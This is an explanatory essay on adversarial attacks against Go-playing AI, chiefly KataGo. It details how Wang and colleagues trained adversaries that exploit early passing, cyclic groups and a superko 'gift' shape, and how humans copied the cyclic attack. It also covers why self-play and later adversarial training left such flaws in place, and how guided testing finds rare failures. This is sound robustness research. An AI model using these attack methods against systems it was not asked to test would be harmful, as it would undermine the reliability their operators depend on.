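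If Shin had been exploiting a blind spot, KataGo would probably have lost points suddenly in a position it had evaluated as safe. The margins alone can't rule out a small error of that kind, because a gain for Shin in one place could have offset losses elsewhere. But the result can be explained without one. When Lantz asked whether the cyclic-group weakness or anything like it had helped Shin, Morse said it had not. He added that the most obvious exploits no longer work, because KataGo has since trained on them.

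The match is some evidence about strength. Morse estimates that Fine Art wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who receive two stones. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two games out of three only 2.8% of the time. Shin probably had a much better chance than that, because he is stronger than most professionals and the casual games allow only a minute per move. Morse also thinks that KataGo was less aggressive than it should have been, because the organisers had turned down features designed for handicap games. If the chances were roughly equal, as the organisers wanted, Shin would win such a match about half the time.

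### Errors without a count of games

The total number of games is known for the Shin match, which had three. Most of the other cases became public because something went wrong, and nobody counted the games in which nothing went wrong. Ten known errors would be alarming in 1,000 reviewed games but much less so in a million.

Experienced users have different impressions of how common such errors are. The amateur who found the missed kill thought in 2021 that engine bugs were becoming rare. A person who offered to prepare the K14 position for training wrote that blind spots like it occur all the time. Both could be right, because someone who sees only their own games may rarely see a serious error, while someone who receives difficult positions from players around the world could see one every week.

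One member of the rank-inflation thread had used the same small KataGo network since February 2020. He estimated that it found 95% to 99% of his mistakes with fewer than ten playouts per move, and he had never encountered a situation like the ones in the thread. His experience suggests that the known blind spots rarely matter to an amateur reviewing his own games. But he relied on the network to identify his mistakes, so he could easily have missed cases where it was wrong.

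## Were cyclic groups found only by targeted search?

Somebody noticed that Go engines misjudge cyclic groups a year or two before Wang and colleagues trained a program that won games by exploiting this weakness. The program found the weakness independently. Apparently nobody had known before its games that an opponent can get KataGo to build such a group in almost every game and then capture it.

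### What Wu already knew

Wu dates the earlier find to "like 2020 or 2021" in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. He then tested Leela Zero, Facebook's ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo, and all of them made the same mistakes. Wu compares cyclic groups to ladders in another thread, luigi's *Ars Technica article about go*, saying that engines of this type often get both shapes wrong. He sees the new adversary as just the first program that someone had automated to play for such positions.

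Wu's recollections seem to be the only public evidence of the original find, and he doesn't say who made it or how. It did not take a trained adversary. The weakness surfaced through ordinary use if a user noticed a strange evaluation while reviewing a game, or through probing if somebody set up odd positions to test an engine.

Go players also had a name for one version of the shape, the two-headed dragon. A group that forms a loop can live with eyes that would be worthless in an ordinary group, because its stones stay connected around the other side of the loop. Anyone who knew of this exception could have tried it on an engine by hand.

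Wang and colleagues had not heard of the cyclic-group weakness until after they trained their adversary. Their project grew out of the position with a row of disconnected groups, which one of them had built by hand and which exposes a different problem. So a person's probing prompted the automated search but did not direct it toward cyclic groups.

### How often cyclic groups arise

Small loops are common in Go, since the stones around a single eye form one, and engines handle them well. Engines have trouble with large loops that are not already safe for some other reason. Wu estimates that these arise in fewer than one natural game in 1,000. He says a notable case comes up in top professional tournaments and leagues only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

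These figures are an expert's impressions rather than counts, and the professional figure may imply a much lower rate. If top professionals play 5,000 recorded games a year and a notable case occurs every three years, the rate is one game in 15,000. Some of the gap could come from the word "notable", because a cyclic group that no one attacks would not make the news.

Someone who reviews 1,000 games has a 37% chance of never meeting a dangerous cyclic group if the rate is one in 1,000, and a 94% chance if it is one in 15,000. A club player could therefore use KataGo for almost three years without seeing one. Many of those who did see one would have noticed nothing wrong. The engines seem to count a looping group's liberties or eyes several times and so overestimate its safety, but Wu points out in luigi's thread that such a group is often alive anyway, and the engine's assessment is then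 correct by luck.

KataGo had far more exposure than any human. Wang and colleagues count about 57 million self-play games behind the network they attacked. At Wu's upper limit of one in 15,000, about 3,800 of those games would have contained a dangerous cyclic group. The true number may be lower, because Wu believes such groups were even rarer in self-play. But a few thousand examples could easily have failed to correct the error, since the opponent in each was another copy of KataGo.

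### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues chose the strongest KataGo network they could find with a reliable rating, released in June 2022. They kept it fixed throughout, as it would be for anyone attacking a program that its developer has already released. During games, their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary began as a small network with random weights. It needs about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs to evaluate a position. It trained by playing against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from positions where it was its own turn to move. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

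The adversary also used a different tree search from the usual kind, in which an engine models its opponent as choosing moves the way it does itself. The adversary's search instead picked KataGo's replies at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's policy network. This predicts KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search and less well when it searches. The researchers also built a version that reran KataGo's own search at every reply, but this multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

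An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game to a strong opponent and have few successes to learn from. The adversary therefore started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version when it won more than half its games. In the longer of two training runs, once the adversary could beat the strongest KataGo network playing without search, the researchers let KataGo search. They raised its search visits in steps, mostly by doubling, up to 131,072.

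### The passing attack

The first adversary exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early. Tromp–Taylor rules, a simple ruleset for computer Go, end the game after two consecutive passes and score the board more or less as it stands. An empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player. According to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary takes a small corner and scatters weak stones through the rest of the board. KataGo could easily capture most of those stones but passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too and wins, because its corner counts and its scattered stones keep most of KataGo's area from counting.

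KataGo without search lost 1,047 of 1,048 games this way. In a separate sample of 250 games, its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move in every game. The network predicted a 135-point win on average, one move before KataGo lost by 86 points.

The attack took only about 20 days of computing on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. But it fails once KataGo looks far enough ahead. With eight visits, KataGo lost 88% of games to an adversary that simulated its search exactly and 15% to one that used a prediction requiring less computing. With 32 visits, KataGo was safe. The first version of the paper had reported a win rate above 80% at 64 visits, but Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of normal matches. Since so little search corrects the error, the attack exposes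 a flaw in KataGo's networks, not a blind spot of the engine as people normally run it.

Several Go players objected in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that the adversary had beaten a ruleset, not KataGo. Wang and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that KataGo had trained on these rules, that they had configured it to use them, and that they had switched off the features that make it pass like a human. KataGo did make a real error under the rules it was playing, but almost no human game uses those rules.

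Some people seem to have found similar tricks by hand. A former moderator of the Online Go Server recalled in the thread that a couple of years earlier a cheat had won games from several accounts by provoking a bot into passing too early. When a second person began copying the trick and the bot's owner did not respond, the moderator shut the affected bots down for a few days. The fix was fairly easy. Another user wrote that he had discovered "this trick" against Leela Zero more than a year before. Neither gave enough detail to establish that it was exactly the same flaw, and the moderator withheld the details on purpose.

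Simple opponents also exposed weaknesses in KataGo when it played without search. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random legal moves near the edge of the board, and it won 45% of its games as White. An earlier KataGo network lost every game to a program that chose uniformly random moves. A developer who had tested the network without search against such programs would have found the problem in an afternoon, although the programs failed once KataGo had at least four visits.

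So the passing flaw could be found without automated search. It is less clear whether the flaw ever surfaced in ordinary play. The cheat was already exploiting the bot when the moderator noticed, but may first have seen the bot pass too early in a normal game.

### The cyclic attack

To remove this flaw, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when every other legal move was inside its own secure territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified KataGo. They then trained a new adversary from scratch against it.

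In a comment on Gleave and colleagues' summary of the work, Gleave recalls that the team doubted this search could beat the modified KataGo and considered cancelling it. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped.

An expert on the team examined games from different stages of training. At first, the adversary had no strategy that a human could recognize. After about 220 million training steps, it was surrounding large groups with a tangle of kos and stones that KataGo could capture immediately, and KataGo failed to detect that the large group was running out of liberties. This strategy beat KataGo without search but won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The adversary began to rely mainly on cyclic groups at around 270 million steps, but it still struggled against an engine that used search until nearly 500 million.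 If the researchers had stopped at 400 million steps, they could reasonably have reported that KataGo was safe at its normal strength.

The strongest version came at 545 million steps. Its training took 2,223 V100 days, equivalent to about six years on one processor and 14% of the computation behind KataGo. A version that had used 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the modified KataGo with 4,096 visits. The final version had these results against the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing:

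| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates are rough because each comes from only 50 games. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% at one million visits and from 58% to 84% at ten million, so the difference between them could be chance. The drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance. More search clearly helped KataGo, but the attack still won most games at ten million visits.

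Wang and colleagues describe a game that shows how the attack works. KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits, put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10 because the adversary opened so badly. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small, dead-looking group in one quarter of the board, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded KataGo's stones over more than 100 moves, while those stones joined into a loop. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the group and won by a huge margin, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the group, which decided the game.

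KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture. As the adversary trained, KataGo's last chance to save itself also came earlier. It came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 wins by an earlier version of the adversary against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before in 25 wins by the final version against KataGo with ten million visits. The adversary had apparently learned to make the decisive mistake harder for KataGo to detect by looking ahead.

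The adversary did not learn to play Go well. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In a month of public play on the KGS Go server, it played over 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a novice rank. One weakness of these tests is that the adversary predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, though the researchers doubt that a better model of humans would have helped it much.

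The adversary did poorly against other engines, for a similar reason. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even these results are remarkable for a novice-level player, since both engines ran at settings expected to beat any human. But the win rates are a poor measure of how well those engines evaluate cyclic groups. An experienced player who commented on Gleave and colleagues' post said that all these engines badly misjudge the same final positions. The adversary had memorised how KataGo specifically would behave on the way to those positions, and it left openings that KataGo would ignore but another engine might take by accident.

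### People copy the trick

Human players transferred the attack better than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. FAR AI's *Human games* lists the results. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and the strongest bot then available on KGS. He also captured the cyclic group in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

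He then gave JBXKata005 three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time. A top professional with a nine-stone handicap should practically never lose to anyone, human or machine, so greater skill alone could not explain the nine-stone win. That win is perhaps the clearest single sign that the engine had a specific weakness.

Pelrine's method follows the adversary's. He places a group where the engine will tend to surround it, surrounds the engine's stones from outside, and makes the capture certain before the engine's estimate changes. He also has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

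Club players worked out how to use the cyclic attack without waiting for an expert to do it first. Wang and colleagues published the attack at the end of November 2022, and users of *Potential rank inflation on OGS* started to work out the recipe from the sample games. One posted a short set of diagrams but noted that they left open how to get KataGo to form the loop. Another captured a huge group but still lost, having neglected the rest of the board. Then a user reported beating KataGo at 50 playouts. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 playouts, so the user beat a very strong engine but perhaps not a superhuman one. This was probably the win that a poster in RobertJasiek's thread attributes to a 5-kyu player, a middling club rank, two months before Pelrine's wins made the news.

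The trick spread, and players in the rank-inflation thread reported seeing it on Fox, a large Chinese Go server, and against bots on the analysis site AI-Sensei. Wang pointed to a video in which the Chinese engines Golaxy and Fine Art also seemed to misjudge cyclic groups. People later used the attack to beat Fine Art.

### What the automated search added

The search proved that the flaw decides games. Wu's test positions had shown that several engines misjudge cyclic groups, but not that they would lose games because of it. Until the search led to 973 losses in 1,000 games, a developer with a long list of known errors could reasonably have put this one near the bottom.

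It also supplied a reliable way to bring the situation about. Wang and colleagues' expert looked at ten games that the adversary had lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits, and in every one the adversary had still produced a cyclic group or come within one stone of it. If the same holds for its wins, the situation came up in practically every game, about a thousand times as often as Wu's upper limit of one natural game in 1,000. This frequency turned a curiosity into a serious weakness. The test positions could show what KataGo would get wrong once a cyclic group was on the board, but not that KataGo would help to build one.

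It was partly luck that training produced a strategy people could repeat. Training rewarded only wins, so the adversary might have ended up with a strategy as obscure as its earliest ones. Instead, it found one that Pelrine could learn from game records and that club players could describe in a few diagrams. After that, an attacker didn't need access to KataGo's network or six years of processor time.

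People might have developed the attack without the adversary's games. Some, including the cheat on OGS, were already looking for weaknesses in bots, and a human can play the same bot many times and adjust. People had also known about the misjudgement for a year or two. But there is no sign that anyone used it to win consistently in that time, whereas a club player copied the attack within weeks of seeing it. The hard part was apparently realising that the engine would play moves that let the attack succeed.

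Few people had much reason to look for a vulnerability. When Gleave began the project, about half of those who gave him an opinion thought he was extremely unlikely to find one. The other half thought vulnerabilities obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one.

Wu knew about the misjudgement of cyclic groups before an automated search found it, and it may have surfaced in ordinary use. But as far as anyone knows, the winning strategy came only from a targeted search, which its researchers almost abandoned.

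## Why does self-play correct some errors and leave others?

Silver expected self-play to remove errors like this without anyone looking for them. In an interview, *Playing With, and Against, Computers* (Communications of the ACM), he says his team kept a set of 100 positions that had caused delusions. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned from self-play alone, judged all 100 correctly by the end of training, without special training on them. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order.

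AlphaZero's perfect score is strong evidence about the kind of position the team had collected. If the 100 positions were a random sample of AlphaGo's delusions, the score would mean, with 95% confidence, that AlphaZero still misjudged fewer than 3% of all such delusions. But the team could only collect delusions it had noticed, presumably in games AlphaGo had played, so the set could not include a weakness that those games never exposed. ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which reproduce AlphaZero's method, misjudged cyclic groups badly, and AlphaZero may well have too.

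Silver's observation that training runs repair errors in the same order suggests that the order depends on the errors themselves, perhaps on how often they come up and how hard they are to learn. If chance decided which errors a run repaired, each run would be left with different ones. Instead, separate runs should share the errors that none of them has repaired yet, as the independently trained Go engines did with cyclic groups.

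### What the training games have to contain

Self-play can correct an error when tree search finds a better move or when a game's result contradicts the value network's estimate. Either way, a situation that exposes the mistake has to arise during self-play. If both copies of the engine evaluate a vulnerable group as safe, neither attacks it, so the group survives and the result seems to confirm the estimate.

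How strongly training corrects an error therefore depends on how often the situation arises, how often the opponent then exploits the error, and how much this reduces the chance of winning. These factors also determine how many ordinary games the error loses. So training tends to first correct the errors that ordinary games would reveal most often, and the errors left in a mature engine should mostly be ones that opponents rarely exploit in its games.

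Suppose an engine trains on 50 million games and needs 20,000 examples of losing to an error before it learns to correct it. It loses 1 game in 100 to one error and 1 in 10,000 to another. At those rates, training would supply about 500,000 examples of the first error and 5,000 of the second, so the engine corrects only the first. Its rate of losses from these errors falls from 1.01% to 0.01%, but an opponent who can always bring about the second error still wins every game.

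If this selection argument is right, ordinary failures should become rarer as an engine trains, while failures found by deliberate search should remain. The engine should also correct its errors in a rare kind of position if someone supplies enough examples to train on.

AlphaGo's history fits the first prediction, since the program went from having delusions in a fifth of its games to winning 60 straight as Master. Evidence from outside cyclic groups also supports the third. *Igo Hatsuyoron* 120, the old problem on which earlier engines failed, contains a formation in which more than a dozen stones are one move from capture, but capturing them at the wrong time loses a larger fight. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that an engine with only normal training is "basically hopeless" there because the formation is so rare. KataGo began to find new moves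 about halfway through a week of training on the problem. On the 9-by-9 board, a few months of special training made the network much better, but its evaluations of many lines were still questionable.

Ladders are common in human games, yet self-play engines misjudged them, so rarity seems to be only part of the explanation for the errors that remain. A network apparently needs a method it can learn as well as enough examples.

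### Counting liberties round a loop

KataGo's network was mainly convolutional, so in most of its layers each point on the board received information only from the points next to it, and information took many layers to cross the board. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post about the attack, Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, and that this method fails on cyclic groups.

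Suppose that 16 stones stand in a line and each contributes one liberty. Every layer passes the totals one stone further in both directions. The totals stop growing once they reach the ends of the line, and each stone arrives at the correct count of 16. If the line is bent into a ring, there are no ends, and the totals keep going round. After *t* layers, a stone has received *t* liberties from each side and has one of its own, so it counts

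1 + 2t

After 40 layers, the method counts 81 liberties for the ring instead of 16. A real network is much messier, but the example shows how a method that is exact for a line can make a doomed ring look safe.

A correct method would have to track which stones a total had already passed. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn. He writes in luigi's thread that the simple method works on at least 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it. Small loops cause no trouble because a few layers can recognise the whole shape.

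The best evidence for the theory comes from editing positions. Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and broke the loop while keeping the inner group surrounded. The misjudgement went away, whether the large group's liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside it. One objection in the post was that KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems with interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports the theory, since the network fails only when a large loop is present.

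Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. There is better evidence that the loop matters than that double counting occurs, because nobody seems to have traced the calculation inside a network. Double counting also predicts only one kind of mistake, in which the engine overestimates a group's safety. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one participant argues that an engine which hasn't learned a concept will make errors in both directions. The Go Magic interview gives a possible source of the opposite mistake. Players usually count an eye as worthless if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, and a network that applied this rule to a two-headed dragon would misjudge a living group as dead.

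### Testing a different kind of network

If the problem were only that convolutional networks pass information locally, a network without that restriction should avoid it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can affect any other within a single layer. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

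The researchers trained the transformer through self-play for 563 V100 days and estimated that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. FAR AI reports that one win was a rematch in which the professional Ryan Li agreed to avoid a particular pattern. With so little training, the engine evidently still had gaps that a strong human could find in a few games, as we would expect from the selection argument.

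The transformer also misjudged cyclic groups, even on an 11-by-11 board. After further training against it, a version of the original adversary won 78% of games when the transformer had 65,536 visits. That adversary's total training took almost five times as much computation as the transformer's. A more telling result is that the original adversary, which plays at the level of a novice and had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the problem, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might not have it. They suspect self-play, because an engine that only plays equally strong opponents may not explore enough.

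A later experiment suggests that the type of network still matters. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The networks played the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a cyclic pattern, 30 times from each position. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the mixed network lost 24%. The mixed network also predicted whether a ladder works with 80% accuracy, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

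Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million human games rather than on self-play, and the convolutional one still had severe trouble with loops. Self-play is therefore less likely to be the essential cause, and it is more likely that any training data with few dangerous loops will produce the flaw. The comparison is imperfect because the networks were small and might have lost some of the positions through general weakness. Still, it supports the part of Wu's account about scarce data, which the transformer result doesn't contradict.

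### Starting games from cyclic positions

KataGo's own training was a larger test of the same idea. In December 2022, Wu began starting some of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. Tseng and colleagues put the initial share at 0.08%. It grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of cyclic position and Wu added them.

After two months, Wu reported that the network's move choices and estimates had changed dramatically in many positions with cyclic groups. Successive networks were still improving, though some kinds of position were harder to learn. He took this as further evidence that cyclic groups had been much rarer in normal self-play.

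The starting share of 0.08% is slightly below Wu's upper limit of 0.1% for natural games. Perhaps dangerous loops were far rarer in self-play than that limit allows. Or the games in the 0.08% may each teach much more than a natural game, because they begin with the loop already in danger and an engine only has to find the capture by chance to learn that the group was not safe.

The training worked against the attack it was based on. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply over several hundred million training steps and eventually reached zero. But Wang and colleagues resumed the adversary's training against a May 2023 KataGo network that had received five months of the new training, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that won 65% against the December 2023 network with the same amount of search.

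Wu added positions from that attack in February 2024. An earlier, fuller version of Tseng and colleagues' *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the adversary's win rate then dropped from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, faster than the original adversary's had. KataGo may have been able to build on what it had already learned about loops. But another adversary then beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits, using a larger, oblong loop. This took 293 V100 days of additional training, less than 1% of the computation used to train the network it defeated.

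KataGo had learned a lot about the loops in its training games without learning a rule that covers all loops. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that examples may never be enough, because fights between groups vary in the number of liberties on each side, which liberties the groups share, the size of their eyes, whether there is a ko and how many groups take part. Ten such features with three possible values each would give 59,049 combinations. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that "needle-in-a-haystack weaknesses" remain. He adds that humans can often understand the idea from a few examples.

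### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against new attacks for nine rounds, starting from the network that Wang and colleagues had beaten. In each round, KataGo trained until it could resist the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, dozens of times the share that Wu used.

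At 256 visits, each version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its current adversary. But the last adversary still won 42% of games against the last KataGo at 65,536 visits. The table compares this result with the other defences' results. The training shares include all earlier training that the adversary built on.

| Engine | New attack | Engine's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of the engine's |
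|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
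| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to attack. The separate adversary in the table had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. It won most games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training had stopped improving it. The adversary from the final round did much better at high visit counts, perhaps because it had adapted to each version in turn.

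Every version of KataGo could still beat the earlier adversaries, given at least 16 visits. One commenter on *Go has been un-solved* had predicted that in such a contest KataGo would instead forget how to guard against loops in one corner as it learned to guard against them in another. Tseng and colleagues credit the result to the training data, which still contained games from all previous rounds. The adversaries kept winning by finding variations that KataGo had not yet seen.

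The repair may also have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The starting network won 66% of its games against the final version at 4,096 visits. The researchers had switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to simplify the experiment, which could explain some or all of the difference. But if learning about loops uses capacity that would otherwise go towards ordinary positions, self-play would favour a network that never learned about them.

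So far, Go engines have behaved more like image classifiers, where training against one misleading pattern leaves a system open to slightly different ones. When the cyclic attack first appeared, a participant in the rank-inflation thread asked whether KataGo could learn such concepts one at a time until no obvious ones were left. The hope was that a rough grasp of each would be enough, because search would fill in the gaps. Search helps, but it hasn't filled them even at 65,536 visits, and the variations that defeat KataGo make little difference to a human. An amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop. Against the separate adversary in the table, a player only has to avoid filling in their own group's last liberty.

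Tseng and colleagues see some grounds for hope. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. With a faster way to generate varied attacks, KataGo might eventually train on enough of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might reach positions an engine never reaches against itself.

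### The gift attack

One of the adversaries Tseng and colleagues trained found a weakness unrelated to loops. They started its training from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use cyclic groups, so that the new one would explore other strategies.

The attack depends on superko, a rule against recreating any earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly adds a second stone to one that the adversary can capture. The adversary takes both stones with a single stone of its own, and KataGo needs to take that stone back. But doing so would restore the position from before KataGo added the second stone, so the rule forbids it. The adversary has arranged the board so that one of its dead groups comes back to life when KataGo can't recapture.

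KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. Wu's best guess about the cause is that the same shape comes up reasonably often in real games, where a different order of moves makes superko irrelevant and the shape harmless. The network's estimates in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule, so it had apparently learned that the shape is safe and that the rule can be ignored.

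Ordinary games contain too few cyclic groups for a network to learn to handle them correctly. They contain many examples of the gift shape, but those examples train the network to misjudge it. If the shape were harmless in 9,999 games out of 10,000, a network that always treated it as harmless would almost never lose as a result, and more games of the same kind would only reinforce the habit. The selection argument therefore depends on the frequency of the exact circumstances in which an error matters, which can be very rare even when the shape is common.

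The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so search corrects it more easily than the misjudgement of a cyclic group. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo needs to be superhuman. After Wu added positions from the attack to the training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

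### KataGo since 2024

The most recent network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. KataGo also released larger networks that month, but testing them would have required extra engineering. Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026.

KataGo has also changed its architecture. Its strongest network in 2026 uses a transformer design and makes fewer misreads in complicated fights, an improvement in ordinary use, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the analysis site AI Sensei. Ju and colleagues' results suggest that the new design could also help with loops, but the vision transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that it has solved the problem. If a new attack still takes roughly 293 V100 days of further training, testing this would take very little compute compared with training the engine.

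## How much does targeted search find that sampling misses?

The simplest alternative to attacking a new KataGo network is to let people use it and wait for a strange loss. For rare failures, the wait soon becomes too long for any tester. A targeted search can sometimes find the same failures in minutes, but its results may reveal little about how often they would occur in ordinary play.

### How long sampling takes

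Suppose a failure occurs with probability *p* in each game, independently of the other games. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* games is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure has to bring this down to 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works for small *p* because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Failure rate | Games needed for a 95% chance of one failure |
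|---|---:|
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 |

AlphaGo had delusions at a rate of one in five games, so a tester could be fairly sure of seeing one within an afternoon or two. Someone who plays one game a day would need about eight years to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 games, and more than 8,000 years for one that occurs once in a million.

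By the same formula, if *n* games contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This gave the 5% limit from Master's 60 wins. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of good driving. By the 3/n rule, its cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash before it could be confident that they were worth selling.

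Measuring a failure rate takes far more trials than seeing one failure. After *k* failures, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimated rate, so a tester needs about 100 failures to bring the error down to 10%. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a robot controller that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and 100 failures take about 280,000. If a physical robot failed at the same rate, 50 test runs would have less than a 2% chance of including a failure.

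These numbers hold only if the tester recognises every failure. A tester who notices only half of them needs twice as many games. The test games must also resemble the games the tester cares about, so 3,000 clean games against club players give no upper bound on the failure rate against professionals.

### Why a search can be faster

A failure can be rare and still be easy to reach deliberately. For example, a failure that requires 20 independent conditions, each present in half of all games, occurs in about one game in a million. But if a tester can set the conditions, and the engine plays slightly worse each time another one is met, the tester can change one condition at a time, keep the changes that make it play worse, and reach the failure in at most 21 games.

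Now suppose that the engine plays perfectly until all 20 conditions are met. The failure is as rare as before, but the tester has no clues and must try about half a million combinations on average. A fast search therefore needs control over the situation and some sign that it is getting closer.

The cyclic attack was hard to find partly because KataGo gave so little sign of trouble before it lost. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversary against weak versions of KataGo first. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had used a similar idea in 2018 and compared it directly with random testing.

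The experiments used two kinds of trained agent. One drove a simulated car and failed if the car hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell over. The tester could choose only the starting condition, which was the shape of the track or the body's initial pose. Random testing drew starting conditions from their usual distribution until one led to a failure.

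For the guided test, the researchers trained a small network to predict which starts would cause a failure. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from failures that earlier versions of the agents had during their training. The tester then drew 1,000 normal starts for the car, or 10,000 for the body, and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent didn't fail, the tester drew a new set.

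For the median driving agent, random testing needed about 1,000 runs to find a failure and guided testing needed five. For the median humanoid agent, random testing needed 110,000 runs and guided testing needed 33. Across agents, guided testing reduced the number of runs by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. A tester using only random runs would have needed about 330,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall, more than the researchers had used to train it.

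The saving in time was smaller because the prediction network also needed training. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a humanoid failure. Guided testing took six minutes, plus 70 minutes of training, which made it 61 times faster overall. The comparison is unusually fair because every start that the guided test used could have come up in random testing. The failures it found could therefore also occur in normal operation.

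The method works only if the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. KataGo's trouble with cyclic groups probably meets this condition, since every version seems to have had it. The method might miss a weakness that appeared only late in training.

A search without a useful signal can do no better than chance. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compared random testing with two programs that repeatedly make small changes to a test and concentrate on the changes that make an agent do worse. With 5,000 tests per task, both programs found more failures than random testing in six of seven control tasks. In the seventh, landing a simulated spacecraft, they only tied with it. The agent failed about 0.5% of the time in that task, the lowest rate of the seven, so a guided search should have had the most to gain there.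 The failures were also concentrated in certain parts of the range of starting conditions, but the programs did not exploit this.

### One failure in 130,000 positions

In Go, a search can find a failure in most games even if only a tiny share of the positions it tries cause one. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should have made no difference, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. They used KataGo with 800 visits to check each failure. By its evaluation, the added stones had to barely change either side's chances, and the move the tested engine now chose had to reduce that engine's chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

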